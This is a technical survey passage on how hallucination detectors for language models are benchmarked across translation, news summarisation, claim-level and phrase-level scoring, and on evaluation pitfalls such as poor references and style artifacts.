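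A separate set of 197 Italian translations, 22 of them with small additions, was much harder. The word-matching detector caught 17 of the 22 but raised 59 false alarms. It missed additions of a single word, such as "breathtaking" in front of "view of the sea". The quality estimator, further trained on artificial examples of added text, raised no false alarms but caught only 4.

Only 3 of the 59 false alarms were strictly explicitation. Many of the others came from faulty word matching or looser phrasing, as when "get" became three words in Italian. So a different rule for helpful additions would have changed this detector's precision very little. But the translations date from 2023, and the clearest examples of explicitation came from models that Vasileva and Sim ran in 2025, so the rule may matter more for current systems.

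## How are detectors tested on news summarisation?

A summary, like a translation, can be checked against its source. But unlike a translation, it should leave out most of the source, so one article can have many good summaries that share few words or even few facts. Researchers test detectors on summaries in two ways. In the first, a model summarises articles, a detector scores the summaries using the model's own probabilities or samples, and an automatic metric grades the quality of the same summaries. In the second, people label existing summaries as faithful or unfaithful, and a program with access to the article predicts their labels.

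### XSum and CNN/DailyMail

The two standard datasets both reuse text that news websites had already published. Narayan, Cohen and Lapata built XSum from 226,711 BBC articles from 2010 to 2017 (*Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!*, 2018). Each article begins with an introductory sentence, usually written by the same journalist, which serves as the reference summary. Only the rest of the article serves as the source (*To Point or Not to Point*, 2021). For example, one reference reports that a man and a child died when a light aircraft made an emergency landing on a beach in Portugal, and the source names the beach and describes the victims.

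CNN/DailyMail is based on articles first collected for *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend* (2015) to test reading comprehension. Its reference summaries are the bullet-point highlights that the two websites printed with each article, which can be hard to follow when joined together. For example, *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* (Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues, 2023) shows a summary about an expensive handbag that does not mention the brand, Hermès, until the last sentence.

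| | XSum | CNN | Daily Mail |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Articles | 226,711 | 92,579 | 219,506 |
| Average words per article | 431 | 761 | 653 |
| Average words per summary | 23 | 46 | 55 |
| Average sentences per summary | 1.0 | 3.6 | 3.9 |
| Two-word sequences in the summary that are not in the article | 83% | 54% | 54% |

A system can do well on CNN/DailyMail by copying from the article. In *Get To The Point* (See, Liu and Manning, 2017), the first three sentences of the article had a slightly higher ROUGE-L score than the summaries from the paper's best model, 36.6 against 36.4 on a scale of 0 to 100. On XSum, the first sentence of the article scores only 12. To do better, a system has to reword and combine material from the article, which gives it more opportunities to introduce errors.

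### References that go beyond the article

The opening sentence of a news story often contains facts that the rest of the story doesn't repeat, such as a full name or a year. XSum removes that sentence from the story and uses it as the summary, so the source no longer contains those facts.

Maynez and colleagues had three trained annotators mark the unsupported words in summaries of 500 XSum articles, including both the reference summaries written by journalists and those generated by four systems. In 76.9% of the references, all three annotators marked at least one word as a hallucination. Of all the references, 73.1% added information that was not in the article, and 7.4% misrepresented something in it. The systems' summaries contained hallucinations about as often (73.1% to 79.3%), but misrepresented the article more than twice as often as the journalists' did.

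Zhang and colleagues asked crowd workers to judge, yes or no, whether the reference summaries of 100 articles each from XSum and CNN/DailyMail were faithful. On average, the workers rated 37% of the XSum references faithful, compared with 84% for CNN/DailyMail. They were more lenient than Maynez and colleagues' annotators.

Models can learn to write unfaithful summaries from XSum's reference summaries. Zhang and colleagues tested a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. People rated 97% of its XSum summaries faithful when the prompt contained no examples, but only 77% when it included five XSum references as examples.

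#### Contradictions and additions

An unfaithful summary either contradicts the article or makes a claim that the article neither confirms nor rules out. Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021), in *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*, illustrate both with a short text reporting that the US regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019 and that trials of a COVID-19 vaccine have begun.

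A summary that says the regulator rejected the Ebola vaccine contradicts this text. A summary that says China has started trials of a COVID-19 vaccine adds to it, because the text does not say where the trials are. China did start trials in 2020, so the addition is true but unfaithful to the text, like the year 2016 in the summary about Zac Goldsmith. A program that reads only the text has no basis for accepting the claim about China while rejecting the same claim about a country that had not started trials.

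Maynez and colleagues classify hallucinations slightly differently, according to where the material came from. Suppose an article mentions Barack Obama and the office of president but never says that he holds it. They count "President Obama" as an intrinsic hallucination because it combines two things from the article in a way the article doesn't support, although it is true and contradicts nothing.

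### Why confidence is a weak signal

When a model summarises an article, it has to choose what to mention first, which facts to leave out and how to phrase the rest. Each choice spreads its probability over several good options. *On Hallucination and Predictive Uncertainty in Conditional Language Generation* (2021) separates this harmless uncertainty from the kind that matters by splitting the entropy of the next word into two parts:

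$$H = -\sum_{v \in S} p(v)\log p(v) \;-\; \sum_{v \in U} p(v)\log p(v),$$

where $S$ contains the words that suit the source at that point and $U$ the words that do not. Two invented cases show how total entropy can mislead a detector:

| | Suitable words | Unsuitable words | Chance of a hallucination | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| The summary could open with any of four facts | Four, with probability 0.25 each | None | 0% | 1.39 |
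| The model is about to add a year that the article does not give | One, with probability 0.05 | One, with probability 0.95 | 95% | 0.20 |

Entropy is seven times higher in the harmless case. The probability of the chosen word is just as misleading, since it is 0.25 for a faithful opening and 0.95 for the invented year. A detector cannot use the second sum alone, because separating it out requires knowing which words the article supports, which is what the detector is meant to determine. Even the second sum would not help much here. It is only 0.05 for the invented year, because $p \log p$ is close to zero when $p$ is close to 1.

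A model can be this confident about an unsupported detail because training raises the probability of the words in the reference summaries, whether or not the article supports them. Most XSum references contain something the article doesn't support, so a model trained on them may learn to include a year in a sentence about an election even when the article doesn't give one.

*Mutual Information Alleviates Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (2022) proposes another cause of hallucination. When a model is unsure how to continue, it may favour words that are common in general but unrelated to the article. If so, hallucinations should begin when the model is highly uncertain, and its confidence would help detect them after all.

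*Correction with Backtracking Reduces Hallucination in Summarization* (2023) reports that the probability Flan-T5 XL gave to each word of the summaries annotated by Maynez and colleagues dropped markedly where a hallucination began. But other systems had written those summaries, so the result doesn't show that a model gives low probability to its own hallucinations. A drop at one word can also disappear in an average over the whole summary. In Vashurin and colleagues' tests on XSum, where models wrote the summaries themselves, most scores based on token probabilities had a PRR near zero or below.

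### Overlap with a single reference

The grading method may partly explain those low PRRs. Vashurin and colleagues graded XSum summaries with ROUGE-L and AlignScore. They describe both as comparing the output with the reference text, so neither grade depends directly on what the article says.

ROUGE-L has the same weakness with summaries as with answers to questions. One system's summary of the article about Zac Goldsmith's nomination described a made-up Conservative called Zac Goldwin who wanted to be Labour's candidate. It scored 36.4, only slightly below the 37.5 for a summary that named the right man and election but wrongly called him a former candidate.

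Overlap is also a poor measure of quality because a good summary may select different facts from those in the reference. On XSum, an unfaithful summary gains points for correctly guessing a detail that is in the reference but not the article, and a faithful summary loses points for leaving it out.

Maynez and colleagues compared several metrics with their annotators' judgements of faithfulness. The rank correlation was 0.16 for ROUGE-L and 0.43 for an entailment model that compared the summary with the article. They then used the entailment model to select the best of four systems' summaries for each article. Compared with always using the strongest system, this raised the share of faithful summaries from 26.9% to 31.5% but lowered ROUGE-L from 31.3 to 28.9.

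Zhang and colleagues ranked whole systems instead of individual summaries. On CNN/DailyMail, systems with higher ROUGE-L scores tended to be more faithful, with a rank correlation of 0.54. On XSum, ROUGE-L had a correlation of −0.27 with faithfulness but 0.71 with coherence. They conclude that metrics like ROUGE-L work best for qualities that the references have.

Better references should therefore help. *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization* (2025) replaces the original references with summaries written by language models. This could remove the unsupported details, but a single reference would still reflect only one of many possible choices of which facts to include.

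He, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Trust the Performance Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, tested how much the choice of metric affects the evaluation of detectors. They ran 14 uncertainty methods and graded the summaries with 31 metrics, some of which used GPT-3.5 as a judge. For Llama 2's summaries of emails, sequence probability had a PRR of 0.21 when the summaries were graded with ROUGE-L. When GPT-3.5 judged consistency, the PRR was 0.10 if it was given the email and −0.25 if it was given the reference summary instead, although the detector's scores were the same in all three cases. The researchers ran each experiment only once, so small differences between methods mean little, but a change of this size could reverse a published ranking.

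### Selective generation

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) made an early attempt to use human ratings. They wanted a system that shows a summary only when it is likely to be good, which they called selective generation. They trained the summariser PEGASUS on XSum, then also gave it other kinds of text, including CNN and Daily Mail articles, Reddit stories and chat conversations. It could fail badly on unfamiliar text. For some CNN articles, its whole summary was "All images are copyrighted".

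The detector measured how unusual the summariser's hidden states were. It took their Mahalanobis distance from the XSum training data and subtracted their distance from a broad sample of web text, so a positive score meant that a case looked more like the general web than like XSum. The score separated CNN/DailyMail cases from XSum cases with an AUROC of 0.96. Perplexity reached only 0.42, because the model was, if anything, more confident on the unfamiliar articles. These AUROCs measure how well a score identifies unfamiliar text, not how well it identifies bad summaries.

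Crowd workers rated the quality of 100 summaries from each of four datasets on a scale from 1 to 5. The table gives the rank correlation between each score and these ratings. A higher value of any score should indicate a better summary.

| Score | XSum only | All four datasets |
|---|---:|---:|
| Perplexity | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| Unfamiliarity of the output | 0.05 | 0.39 |
| Both, combined by rank | 0.25 | 0.42 |
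| Entailment model that reads the source | 0.34 | 0.38 |

Unfamiliarity barely predicts which XSum summaries are good. It correlates with quality over all four datasets largely because it identifies the datasets on which the summariser does badly. That is useful in a product where users may paste in anything, but not for finding one bad summary among many of ordinary news stories. On XSum alone, the entailment model, which reads the article, scored best.

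Ren and colleagues also plotted the average rating of the remaining summaries as the system withheld more. This plot is a rejection curve without the scaling that turns it into PRR. The average rating was highest at almost every point when the system used the combined score, and it withheld most of the Reddit and chat summaries first. The ratings covered overall quality, so the experiment does not show how many hallucinations each score would catch.

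### Benchmarks for programs that read the article

Researchers have also built datasets of stored summaries with human labels for faithfulness. They use these datasets mainly to test external checkers, such as entailment models and LLM judges.

FRANK, by Pagnoni and colleagues, contains 2,250 summaries by pre-chatbot systems, with five systems for CNN/DailyMail and four for XSum. Three crowd workers who had passed a test judged whether each sentence was faithful to the article. If they found it unfaithful, they chose from seven types of error, including a wrong person or thing, a wrong time or place, a pronoun with no clear referent, and information from outside the article. The workers' chance-corrected agreement on whether a sentence was faithful was 0.58. Their majority verdict agreed much better with an expert's, at 0.86 on 201 sentences. The workers' agreement on the type of error was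 only 0.39.

The workers found errors in 92% of the XSum summaries and 43% of the CNN/DailyMail ones. A metric could therefore seem accurate just by giving XSum summaries lower scores. Pagnoni and colleagues removed this effect by using correlations that control for the dataset and the system. The entailment-based checker FactCC then had a correlation of 0.36 with human judgements on CNN/DailyMail but only 0.07 on XSum. The researchers suggest that such checkers fail to flag information from outside the article, which is especially common in XSum summaries. FactCC also did worse on summaries from newer, pretrained models, whose mistakes looked less like the artificial ones its developers had trained it on.

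*SummaC* (2021) brings together six datasets, including FRANK, and uses balanced accuracy as its main statistic:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{unfaithful summaries flagged}}{\text{all unfaithful summaries}} + \frac{\text{faithful summaries accepted}}{\text{all faithful summaries}}\right).$$

A checker that flags everything, or nothing, scores 50%. The best checker used an entailment model to compare each sentence of the summary with each sentence of the article, then combined the results. It averaged 74.4% across the datasets, with individual scores from 62.7% to 89.5%.

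AggreFact, from *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization* (2022), is a larger collection with separate parts for CNN/DailyMail and XSum. Earlier papers had used at least 16 names for types of error, and AggreFact maps these to one shared set. A later collection, LLM-AggreFact, adds text by newer language models and covers question answering as well as summaries.

RAGTruth has human labels for text that GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral wrote when summarising articles, answering questions from supplied passages and writing overviews from structured data. It is named after retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system finds relevant documents and gives them to the model with the request. Li and colleagues use RAGTruth and XSum in OpenHalDet, but their models write new outputs and GPT-4o mini labels them, so the original human labels do not apply.

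#### FaithBench

FaithBench contains 750 summaries of 75 articles, ten per article, written by language models including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its designers chose articles on which existing checkers often disagreed, according to *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025). The best checkers then had an accuracy of nearly 50%. The selection partly explains this, because when two checkers give opposite verdicts on a summary, one must be wrong.

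FaithBench also has a separate label, benign, for information that is absent from the article but supported by general knowledge. Annotators marked information as unwanted if it was contradictory or unsupported, and as questionable if they could not decide. For yes-or-no labels, the designers counted benign additions as acceptable, whereas Maynez and colleagues would call them hallucinations. Tamber and colleagues left out the benign and questionable cases, which make up 151 of the 750 summaries by their count. This makes the labels cleaner but removes many of the cases that are hardest to judge.

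### LLM judges and small trained checkers

Tamber and colleagues compared many checkers on four datasets: AggreFact, FaithBench, the summaries in RAGTruth, and meeting summaries from TofuEval. Several of the team work for Vectara, the company behind the HHEM checker. The table gives each checker's balanced accuracy, in per cent, when it judged a whole summary at once. The language models all had the same prompt.

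| Checker | Parameters | AggreFact | RAGTruth | TofuEval | FaithBench |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AlignScore, large | 355 million | 72.7 | 52.8 | 57.4 | 50.3 |
| HHEM 2.1 | 110 million | 76.6 | 64.4 | 69.4 | 52.6 |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck | 7 billion | 79.9 | 79.4 | 78.8 | 55.7 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 55.5 | 62.9 | 55.3 | 60.9 |
| Llama 3.3 | 70 billion | 79.3 | 81.6 | 70.1 | 66.6 |
| GPT-4o | Unknown | 81.6 | 82.6 | 76.3 | 65.9 |
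| o3-mini | Unknown | 82.1 | 79.8 | 69.2 | 68.8 |

Training for the task can make up for a detector's small size. The 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck did much better than the similarly sized Llama 3.1 on every dataset except FaithBench. It came close to GPT-4o on AggreFact and RAGTruth, and scored higher on the meeting summaries. HHEM's score on FaithBench probably understates its ability, because FaithBench used HHEM to choose the difficult articles. HHEM scored only 64.4% on RAGTruth, even though its training data included part of that dataset.

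In some cases, the prompt mattered as much as the model. Changing the prompt raised the 72-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5's score on the meeting summaries from 68.8% to 83.4%. The judge models date from 2024 and early 2025, so these figures do not show what the strongest current models can do.

AlignScore's accuracy matters for tests of confidence detectors because Vashurin and colleagues used it to grade summaries. AlignScore performed reasonably well on AggreFact, which contains older systems' summaries, but was close to chance on RAGTruth and FaithBench. A different cut-off might have raised its balanced accuracy, and Vashurin and colleagues used its scores without a cut-off. The results are therefore a reason to be cautious about the grades, but they do not prove that the grades were wrong.

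Tamber and colleagues also tested FaithJudge, a method that shows the judge the other nine summaries of the same article with their human annotations. With o3-mini as the judge, it caught 322 of the 396 unwanted cases in FaithBench and accepted 176 of the 203 faithful summaries, a balanced accuracy of 84.0%. It also flagged 34 of the 84 summaries with benign additions. Because the method needs existing annotations for each article, it can compare new models on a fixed set of articles but cannot check a summary of a new article.

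For *Averaging Bias* (2026), one person labelled the 492 sentences of 100 summaries from several benchmarks without seeing the original labels. The labels from the judge Qwen3-32B differed from this annotator's on 10% to 14% of sentences, depending on the benchmark, and those from Llama 3.1 8B on up to 29%. These error rates are not comparable with balanced accuracy. If 90% of the sentences were faithful, a judge that labelled every sentence faithful would have an error rate of 10% but a balanced accuracy of 50%. Because only one person labelled the sentences, some of the differences may also be that person's mistakes.

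*A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models* (Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris, 2025) found that LLM judges usually correlate most strongly with human judgements of faithfulness.

### Balanced accuracy and PRR

A judge's 82% on AggreFact and a confidence detector's PRR of about zero on XSum come from different tests, so we can't conclude from them that the judge is far better, though it may well be. The judge read the article and gave a verdict on stored summaries that people had labelled for faithfulness. The confidence detector ranked new summaries by another model, and a metric graded those summaries by their similarity to a reference.

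The grades alone can matter a lot. For example, suppose summaries A and B are faithful but include different facts than the reference does, while C and D repeat an unsupported detail that is also in the reference.

| Summary | Faithful? | Checker's suspicion | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| A | Yes | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| B | Yes | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| D | No | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| C | No | 0.9 | 0.5 |

With a cut-off of 0.5, the checker identifies both unfaithful summaries and accepts both faithful ones, so its balanced accuracy is 100%. But if it discards the summaries one at a time, most suspicious first, the average ROUGE-L score of the rest changes from 0.30 to 0.23, then 0.15, then 0.20. Its PRR is −0.76, much worse than discarding summaries at random.

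To compare the two kinds of detector, researchers would have to run both on the same summaries with the same human labels. He and colleagues did part of this by testing uncertainty methods against human ratings of 100 dialogue summaries from TofuEval. The methods had difficulty reaching a positive PRR on the qualities that people had rated. This suggests poor references are not the only reason for the low scores on XSum, although 100 summaries are too few to settle the question and dialogues differ from news.

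## Should the whole output be scored, or each claim or phrase?

A long output can contain many correct statements and one mistake, so a benchmark has to specify which unit of text gets a label. Suppose a model writes this biography:

> Marie Curie was a physicist and chemist. She was born in Warsaw in 1867. She won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1905 and the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1911. She died in France in 1934.

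Curie won the physics prize in 1903, and everything else is correct.

| Unit | Number of units | Share wrong | What the detector has to do |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Whole output | 1 | 100% | Notice that the text contains an error |
| Sentence | 4 | 25% | Pick out the third sentence |
| Claim | 10 | 10% | Doubt the year of the physics prize but not the prize itself |
| Phrase, counted in words | 37 | 2.7% | Mark "1905" |

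The same change happens in real data. In the dataset of *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026), 20.3% of claims are false, but only 8.3% of the smaller claims they are split into are false. Chance level for AUPRC equals the share of errors, so AUPRCs for different units are not comparable.

Length also matters more when scoring larger units. If each claim independently has a 10% chance of being false, 41% of outputs with five claims and 88% of outputs with twenty will contain at least one error. A detector that only counted words would therefore do well on whole outputs of varying length, even though it had no information about which claims were wrong.

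### Combining small units into larger ones

Belikova and Rykov point out that researchers can usually combine scores for small units into a score for the whole output, but can't split a single score for the output into scores for its parts. For example, RAGTruth marks individual phrases as errors, so researchers can also tell which responses contain an error.

The usual rule is that one false claim makes the whole output false. This can produce many false alarms. If a checker wrongly rejects 5% of true claims, it will reject at least one claim in 40% of entirely correct ten-claim outputs. *DecMetrics* (2025) reports a slight drop in fact-checking performance under this rule and attributes it to minor claims that are hard to verify. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* found that splitting text into small claims helped when each came with its own evidence, but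 could have no effect or do harm when the evidence was coarse or the labels contained mistakes.

### How claim-level tests work

Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification*, tested detectors on individual claims in biographies. The test has four steps:

1. A model writes a biography, and GPT-4 splits it into short claims, such as "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw."
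2. A program finds the words of each claim in the original text and looks up the probabilities of their tokens.
3. The detector combines these into one score per claim. Claim-conditioned probability, for example, scores each word and then takes one minus the product. If "Physics" scores 0.95, "1905" scores 0.6 and every other word scores 1, the claim's uncertainty is $1 - 0.95 \times 0.6 = 0.43$.
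4. A person or a program checks each claim against Wikipedia, and the researchers compute AUROC over all the claims.

In one of the paper's examples, a model wrongly wrote that Madonna had won 20 Grammy Awards. Claim-conditioned probability highlighted the number of awards, while plain probability highlighted a correct claim.

The second step sometimes fails because GPT-4 rewords the text. Fadeeva and colleagues could not match about 5% of the claims from the model Vicuna 13B and left them out. Claims can also share words. "She won the Nobel Prize in Physics" is part of both the claim about the prize and the claim about its year, so uncertainty about the word "Physics" raises the scores of both claims.

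#### What counts as one claim

Language models seem to split text into claims accurately. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers checked 410 claims from 15 responses. One claim misstated the response, and another 13 made no sense on their own, for instance because of an unclear pronoun.

But a text can be accurately split into claims in more than one way. If a program keeps each of Curie's prizes and its year in one claim, the biography has eight claims instead of ten, and the error rate rises from 10% to 12.5%. Two papers that split text differently can therefore report different error rates for the same model.

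Dentan, Canesse and colleagues (2025), in *MUCH*, object that a language model may split the same text into claims differently each time. It also has to write out every claim again, which takes at least as much computation as generating the original output. Their program starts a new claim at punctuation marks and common words such as "the". It always splits a given text the same way, takes 0.2% of the time needed to generate the text, and never fails to match a claim to its tokens.

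*MUCH* contains 4,873 answers split into 20,751 pieces of about six tokens each, so many pieces are closer to phrases than to full statements. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 labelled the pieces, and the researchers kept an answer only if the two models agreed on every piece. This removed about a quarter of the answers, probably including many of the hardest to judge.

#### Why sampling is difficult

Sampling works well for a trivia question because every sample answers the same question. But if a model writes Curie's biography ten times, some versions may never give the year of her physics prize. Those omissions are not evidence against another version's claim that she won it in 1905. Vashurin and colleagues therefore conclude that sampling-based methods cannot work on individual claims.

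Other researchers have adapted sampling instead. *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation* (2024) generates more biographies of the same person and counts how many contain the claim. But this count also depends on how often the model mentions a fact, so a true but minor detail that appears in two of ten biographies scores lower than a common error that appears in nine.

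Another approach is to turn each claim into a question, such as "In what year did Marie Curie win the Nobel Prize in Physics?", and sample short answers. This avoids the problem of missing facts, but needs several extra answers per claim. Each claim must also make sense on its own, because a claim like "She won it in 1905" would produce a question the model could not answer.

### The biography test in four languages

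Fadeeva and colleagues labelled most claims with FactScore, a program that looks up evidence in Wikipedia. On 100 claims that people had also checked, FactScore was only 77.2% accurate. All five detectors had slightly higher AUROCs against the human labels than against FactScore's, as one would expect if FactScore's mistakes pulled every AUROC towards 0.5. Claim-conditioned probability, for example, had an AUROC of 0.78 against the human labels and 0.74 against FactScore's.

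Vashurin and colleagues extended the test in their benchmark and used GPT-4 to label the claims. They discarded the claims that GPT-4 labelled "unknown", which made up at most 8% of the total. The table gives AUROCs for biographies of 100 people.

| Language and model | Claims | Unsupported | Claim-conditioned probability | Sequence probability | P(True) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| English, Mistral 7B | 2,499 | 20.5% | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
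| English, Jais 13B | 1,100 | 16.7% | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Arabic, Jais 13B | 1,031 | 17.4% | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Russian, Vikhr 7B | 3,104 | 58.6% | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| Chinese, Yi 6B | 2,703 | 20.0% | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.61 |

Claim-conditioned probability was best or tied for best every time. This may be partly because it excludes the model's uncertainty about which fact to mention next, and a biography has many facts to choose from.

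The languages are harder to compare because most of the models differ too. The exception is Jais 13B, which was tested in both Arabic and English. Its AUROC was higher in Arabic than in English for claim-conditioned probability, but lower for sequence probability.

The number of claims also makes the results look more precise than they are. Mistral's 2,499 claims come from only 100 biographies, about 25 each, and Vashurin and colleagues note that an early mistake can lead a model to make more. Fadeeva and colleagues found that detectors did best on the opening sentences, possibly because models start with well-known facts, so a test with longer biographies could give the same detectors lower scores.

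#### How well GPT-4 agreed with people

Three annotators checked a sample of claims in each language. GPT-4's accuracy against their labels was 0.98 on 97 English claims and 0.89 on 132 Arabic, 275 Russian and 100 Chinese claims.

An accuracy of 0.89 is less impressive when most claims are true. Only 15.6% of the Russian claims in the sample were false, so a judge that accepted every claim would have been about 84% accurate.

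The Russian sample also doesn't seem typical of the full test. GPT-4 labelled 58.6% of all the Russian claims unsupported. If it agreed with the annotators on 89% of the sample, it labelled at most about 27% of the sample's claims unsupported. Its accuracy on the full Russian set could therefore be quite different from 89%.

### Where a wrong phrase begins and ends

Phrase-level tests require a detector to find exactly where an error is. Dentan and colleagues give the example of an answer with a false price of "$1,699", which the model writes as four tokens: "$", "1", "," and "699". The dollar sign and the comma could also appear in the correct price, so it is arbitrary whether to label them as errors.

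Mu-SHROOM is the best-known test of how well programs can mark the hallucinated parts of a text. The competition covered 14 languages and received 2,618 submissions from 43 teams, according to *SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025). The dataset keeps each annotator's marks separate, so researchers can see how much they disagree.

Belikova and Rykov used these marks to compare ways of scoring a detector. Exact match accepts a phrase only if its start and end both match the reference. Character IoU, or intersection over union, is the number of characters marked by both the detector and the reference, divided by the number marked by either. Character F1 is similar but slightly more lenient.

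They also proposed a new measure, Span Coverage F1, which accepts any marked phrase that lies entirely inside a reference phrase. It is the harmonic mean of

$$P_{\text{cov}} = \frac{\text{marked phrases that lie inside a reference phrase}}{\text{all marked phrases}}$$

and

$$R_{\text{cov}} = \frac{\text{reference phrases that contain a marked phrase}}{\text{all reference phrases}}.$$

Suppose the reference for the Curie biography is "in 1905", which has seven characters including the space.

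| The detector marks | Exact match | Character IoU | Character F1 | Span Coverage F1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| "in 1905" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "1905" | 0 | 0.57 | 0.73 | 1 |
| "in Physics in 1905" | 0 | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0 |
| Only the "i" of "in" | 0 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 1 |

The second row shows the advantage of the new measure, since "1905" is a good answer. Its weakness, shown in the last row, is that a single character inside the error gets full credit, even if it would be of almost no use to a reader.

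#### Scoring annotators against each other

The experiment used 154 English examples with 1,665 sets of marks, about eleven per example. Belikova and Rykov treated each annotator in turn as a detector and used the other annotators' marks as the reference. They built a narrow reference from the characters that a majority of the others had marked, and a wide one from every character that any of them had marked.

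| Measure | Narrow reference | Wide reference | One character per reference phrase |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Exact-match F1 | 0.288 | 0.071 | 0.014 |
| Character F1 | 0.653 | 0.568 | 0.057 |
| Character IoU | 0.561 | 0.462 | 0.031 |
| Span Coverage F1 | 0.410 | 0.750 | 1.000 |

Exact match fell with the wide reference because few people mark everything that at least one of ten others would mark. Span Coverage F1 rose because more of each person's marks lay inside the reference. The annotators' marks were the same in both columns, so a benchmark could raise or lower a detector's score just by changing how it combines those marks.

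The last column comes from a separate check in which the "detector" marked only one character in each reference phrase. The marked characters made up an average of 3.1% of the reference text, but the Span Coverage F1 was still perfect. Belikova and Rykov therefore recommend reporting Span Coverage F1 together with character F1 or IoU.

Annotators had an average IoU of 0.56 when each was compared with the majority of the others, so a detector with an IoU of 0.5 on the same examples would be close to human performance.

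Few of the detectors in the earlier tests can be compared at the phrase level. *When Models Lie, We Learn* (2025), which introduces the phrase-level dataset PsiloQA, notes that most uncertainty methods either score the whole output or need training for a particular model. It therefore tests methods that score each token. A detector based on token probability, with a threshold tuned for each language, had an IoU of 0.46 in English, 0.53 in Finnish and 0.22 in Persian.

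### Testing each step of a check

When a program misses the false date, you can't tell from its final score why. It may have failed to separate out the claim, or it may have found the wrong passage in the source. *PROBE* (Zhang, Belcak and colleagues, 2026) tests four steps separately: splitting the text into claims, finding evidence, judging the evidence and locating the hallucination. For the Curie biography, a program would have to isolate the claim about 1905, find the source sentence about the 1903 prize, recognise the contradiction and mark the year. If each step worked 90% of the time and the failures were independent, the whole check would succeed only 66% of the time.

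The benchmark has 12,000 cases from summarisation, question answering and style transfer (rewriting a text in another style). Current models were weakest at finding evidence, and further training on the benchmark's own examples made them substantially better at it. All the models did considerably better when they checked in several steps than when they gave a verdict in one. An LLM judge may therefore score low partly because it was asked to do the whole check in one step.

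A model can also detect that a text contains an error without being able to locate it. Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, tested 14 models on factual passages, some with planted errors. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most accurate at detecting whether a passage contained an error, at about 84%. Almost all the models scored substantially lower on finding the false phrase and correcting it.

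### Choosing a level

For trivia questions, one label for the whole output is usually enough, because a short answer contains only one claim. Whole-output labels can also be used to evaluate every kind of detector, including those that use sampling.

Whole-output labels are nearly useless for long biographies. If a biography has 25 claims and each has an independent 20% chance of being unsupported, the chance that at least one is unsupported is over 99%. There would be almost no fully correct biographies to compare with the wrong ones, so it is better to score each claim.

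Summaries can be scored either way. A single label suits a system that has to decide whether to show the summary, but claim labels are more useful if the system can delete or correct individual statements. Even a one-sentence XSum summary can combine a supported event with an unsupported year.

For translation, the choice depends on how the scores will be used. A score for each sentence is enough to decide which sentences to translate again. A translator who is going to edit the text would find marked words more useful, as in HalOmi, and could tolerate a marked span that is a word too long or too short.

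## Can a benchmark be solved without detecting hallucinations?

The way researchers obtain a benchmark's wrong answers can make them differ from the right ones in style as well as truth. A detector can then use style to find the wrong answers, without checking whether they are true. *FlashAttention with Statistics* (2026) reports that word count alone gives an AUROC of 0.970 on 10,000 answers from the HaluEval benchmark.

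### Where the errors come from

A benchmark may contain the tested model's own errors, another model's errors, or errors added deliberately. Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on the first kind, since each model answered the questions itself.

*RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) contains errors that six older models made while trying to answer correctly. In one example, a passage recommends 3D ultrasounds between weeks 20 and 32 of pregnancy and adds that the best pictures come between weeks 24 and 30. A model merged the two statements and wrote that the best pictures come between weeks 20 and 32.

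Most errors in HaluBench are deliberate. *Lynx* (2024), which introduced the benchmark, includes a question about which team kicked the longest field goal in an American football game. The planted answer is "Rams", but the Rams' longest was 41 yards and the Chiefs kicked one of 42. Deliberate errors like this usually contradict the text. Niu and colleagues found that models' natural mistakes add unsupported information much more often than they contradict the source.

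Which model wrote an answer matters little for an external checker but a great deal for a detector that relies on the tested model's confidence. Suppose a model gives "U.S. Highway 60", the right answer to a question, a probability of 0.95 and "U.S. Highway 70" a probability of 0.001. If the benchmark supplies "U.S. Highway 70", the detector will easily flag it, but this model would almost never have made that mistake. Its real mistakes come on questions where it gives a wrong answer a higher probability than the right one, and those are harder to catch. A supplied answer can also have a low probability only because the model would have worded it differently.

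Semantic entropy has another problem with supplied answers, because it is calculated from the model's own samples and ignores the answer in the benchmark. If each question appears once with a right answer and once with a wrong one, both copies get the same score. The AUROC is then 0.5, however well the method works on the model's own answers.

Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, compared how well ReDeEP, a detector based on a model's attention and internal predictions, works on that model's own text and on other models' text. With Llama 2 13B, its AUROC was 0.798 on that model's RAGTruth answers and 0.727 on the answers of all six models. With the 7B version, the difference was 0.01. The gap may be partly because the other models' errors are harder for any detector to find.

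### HaluEval

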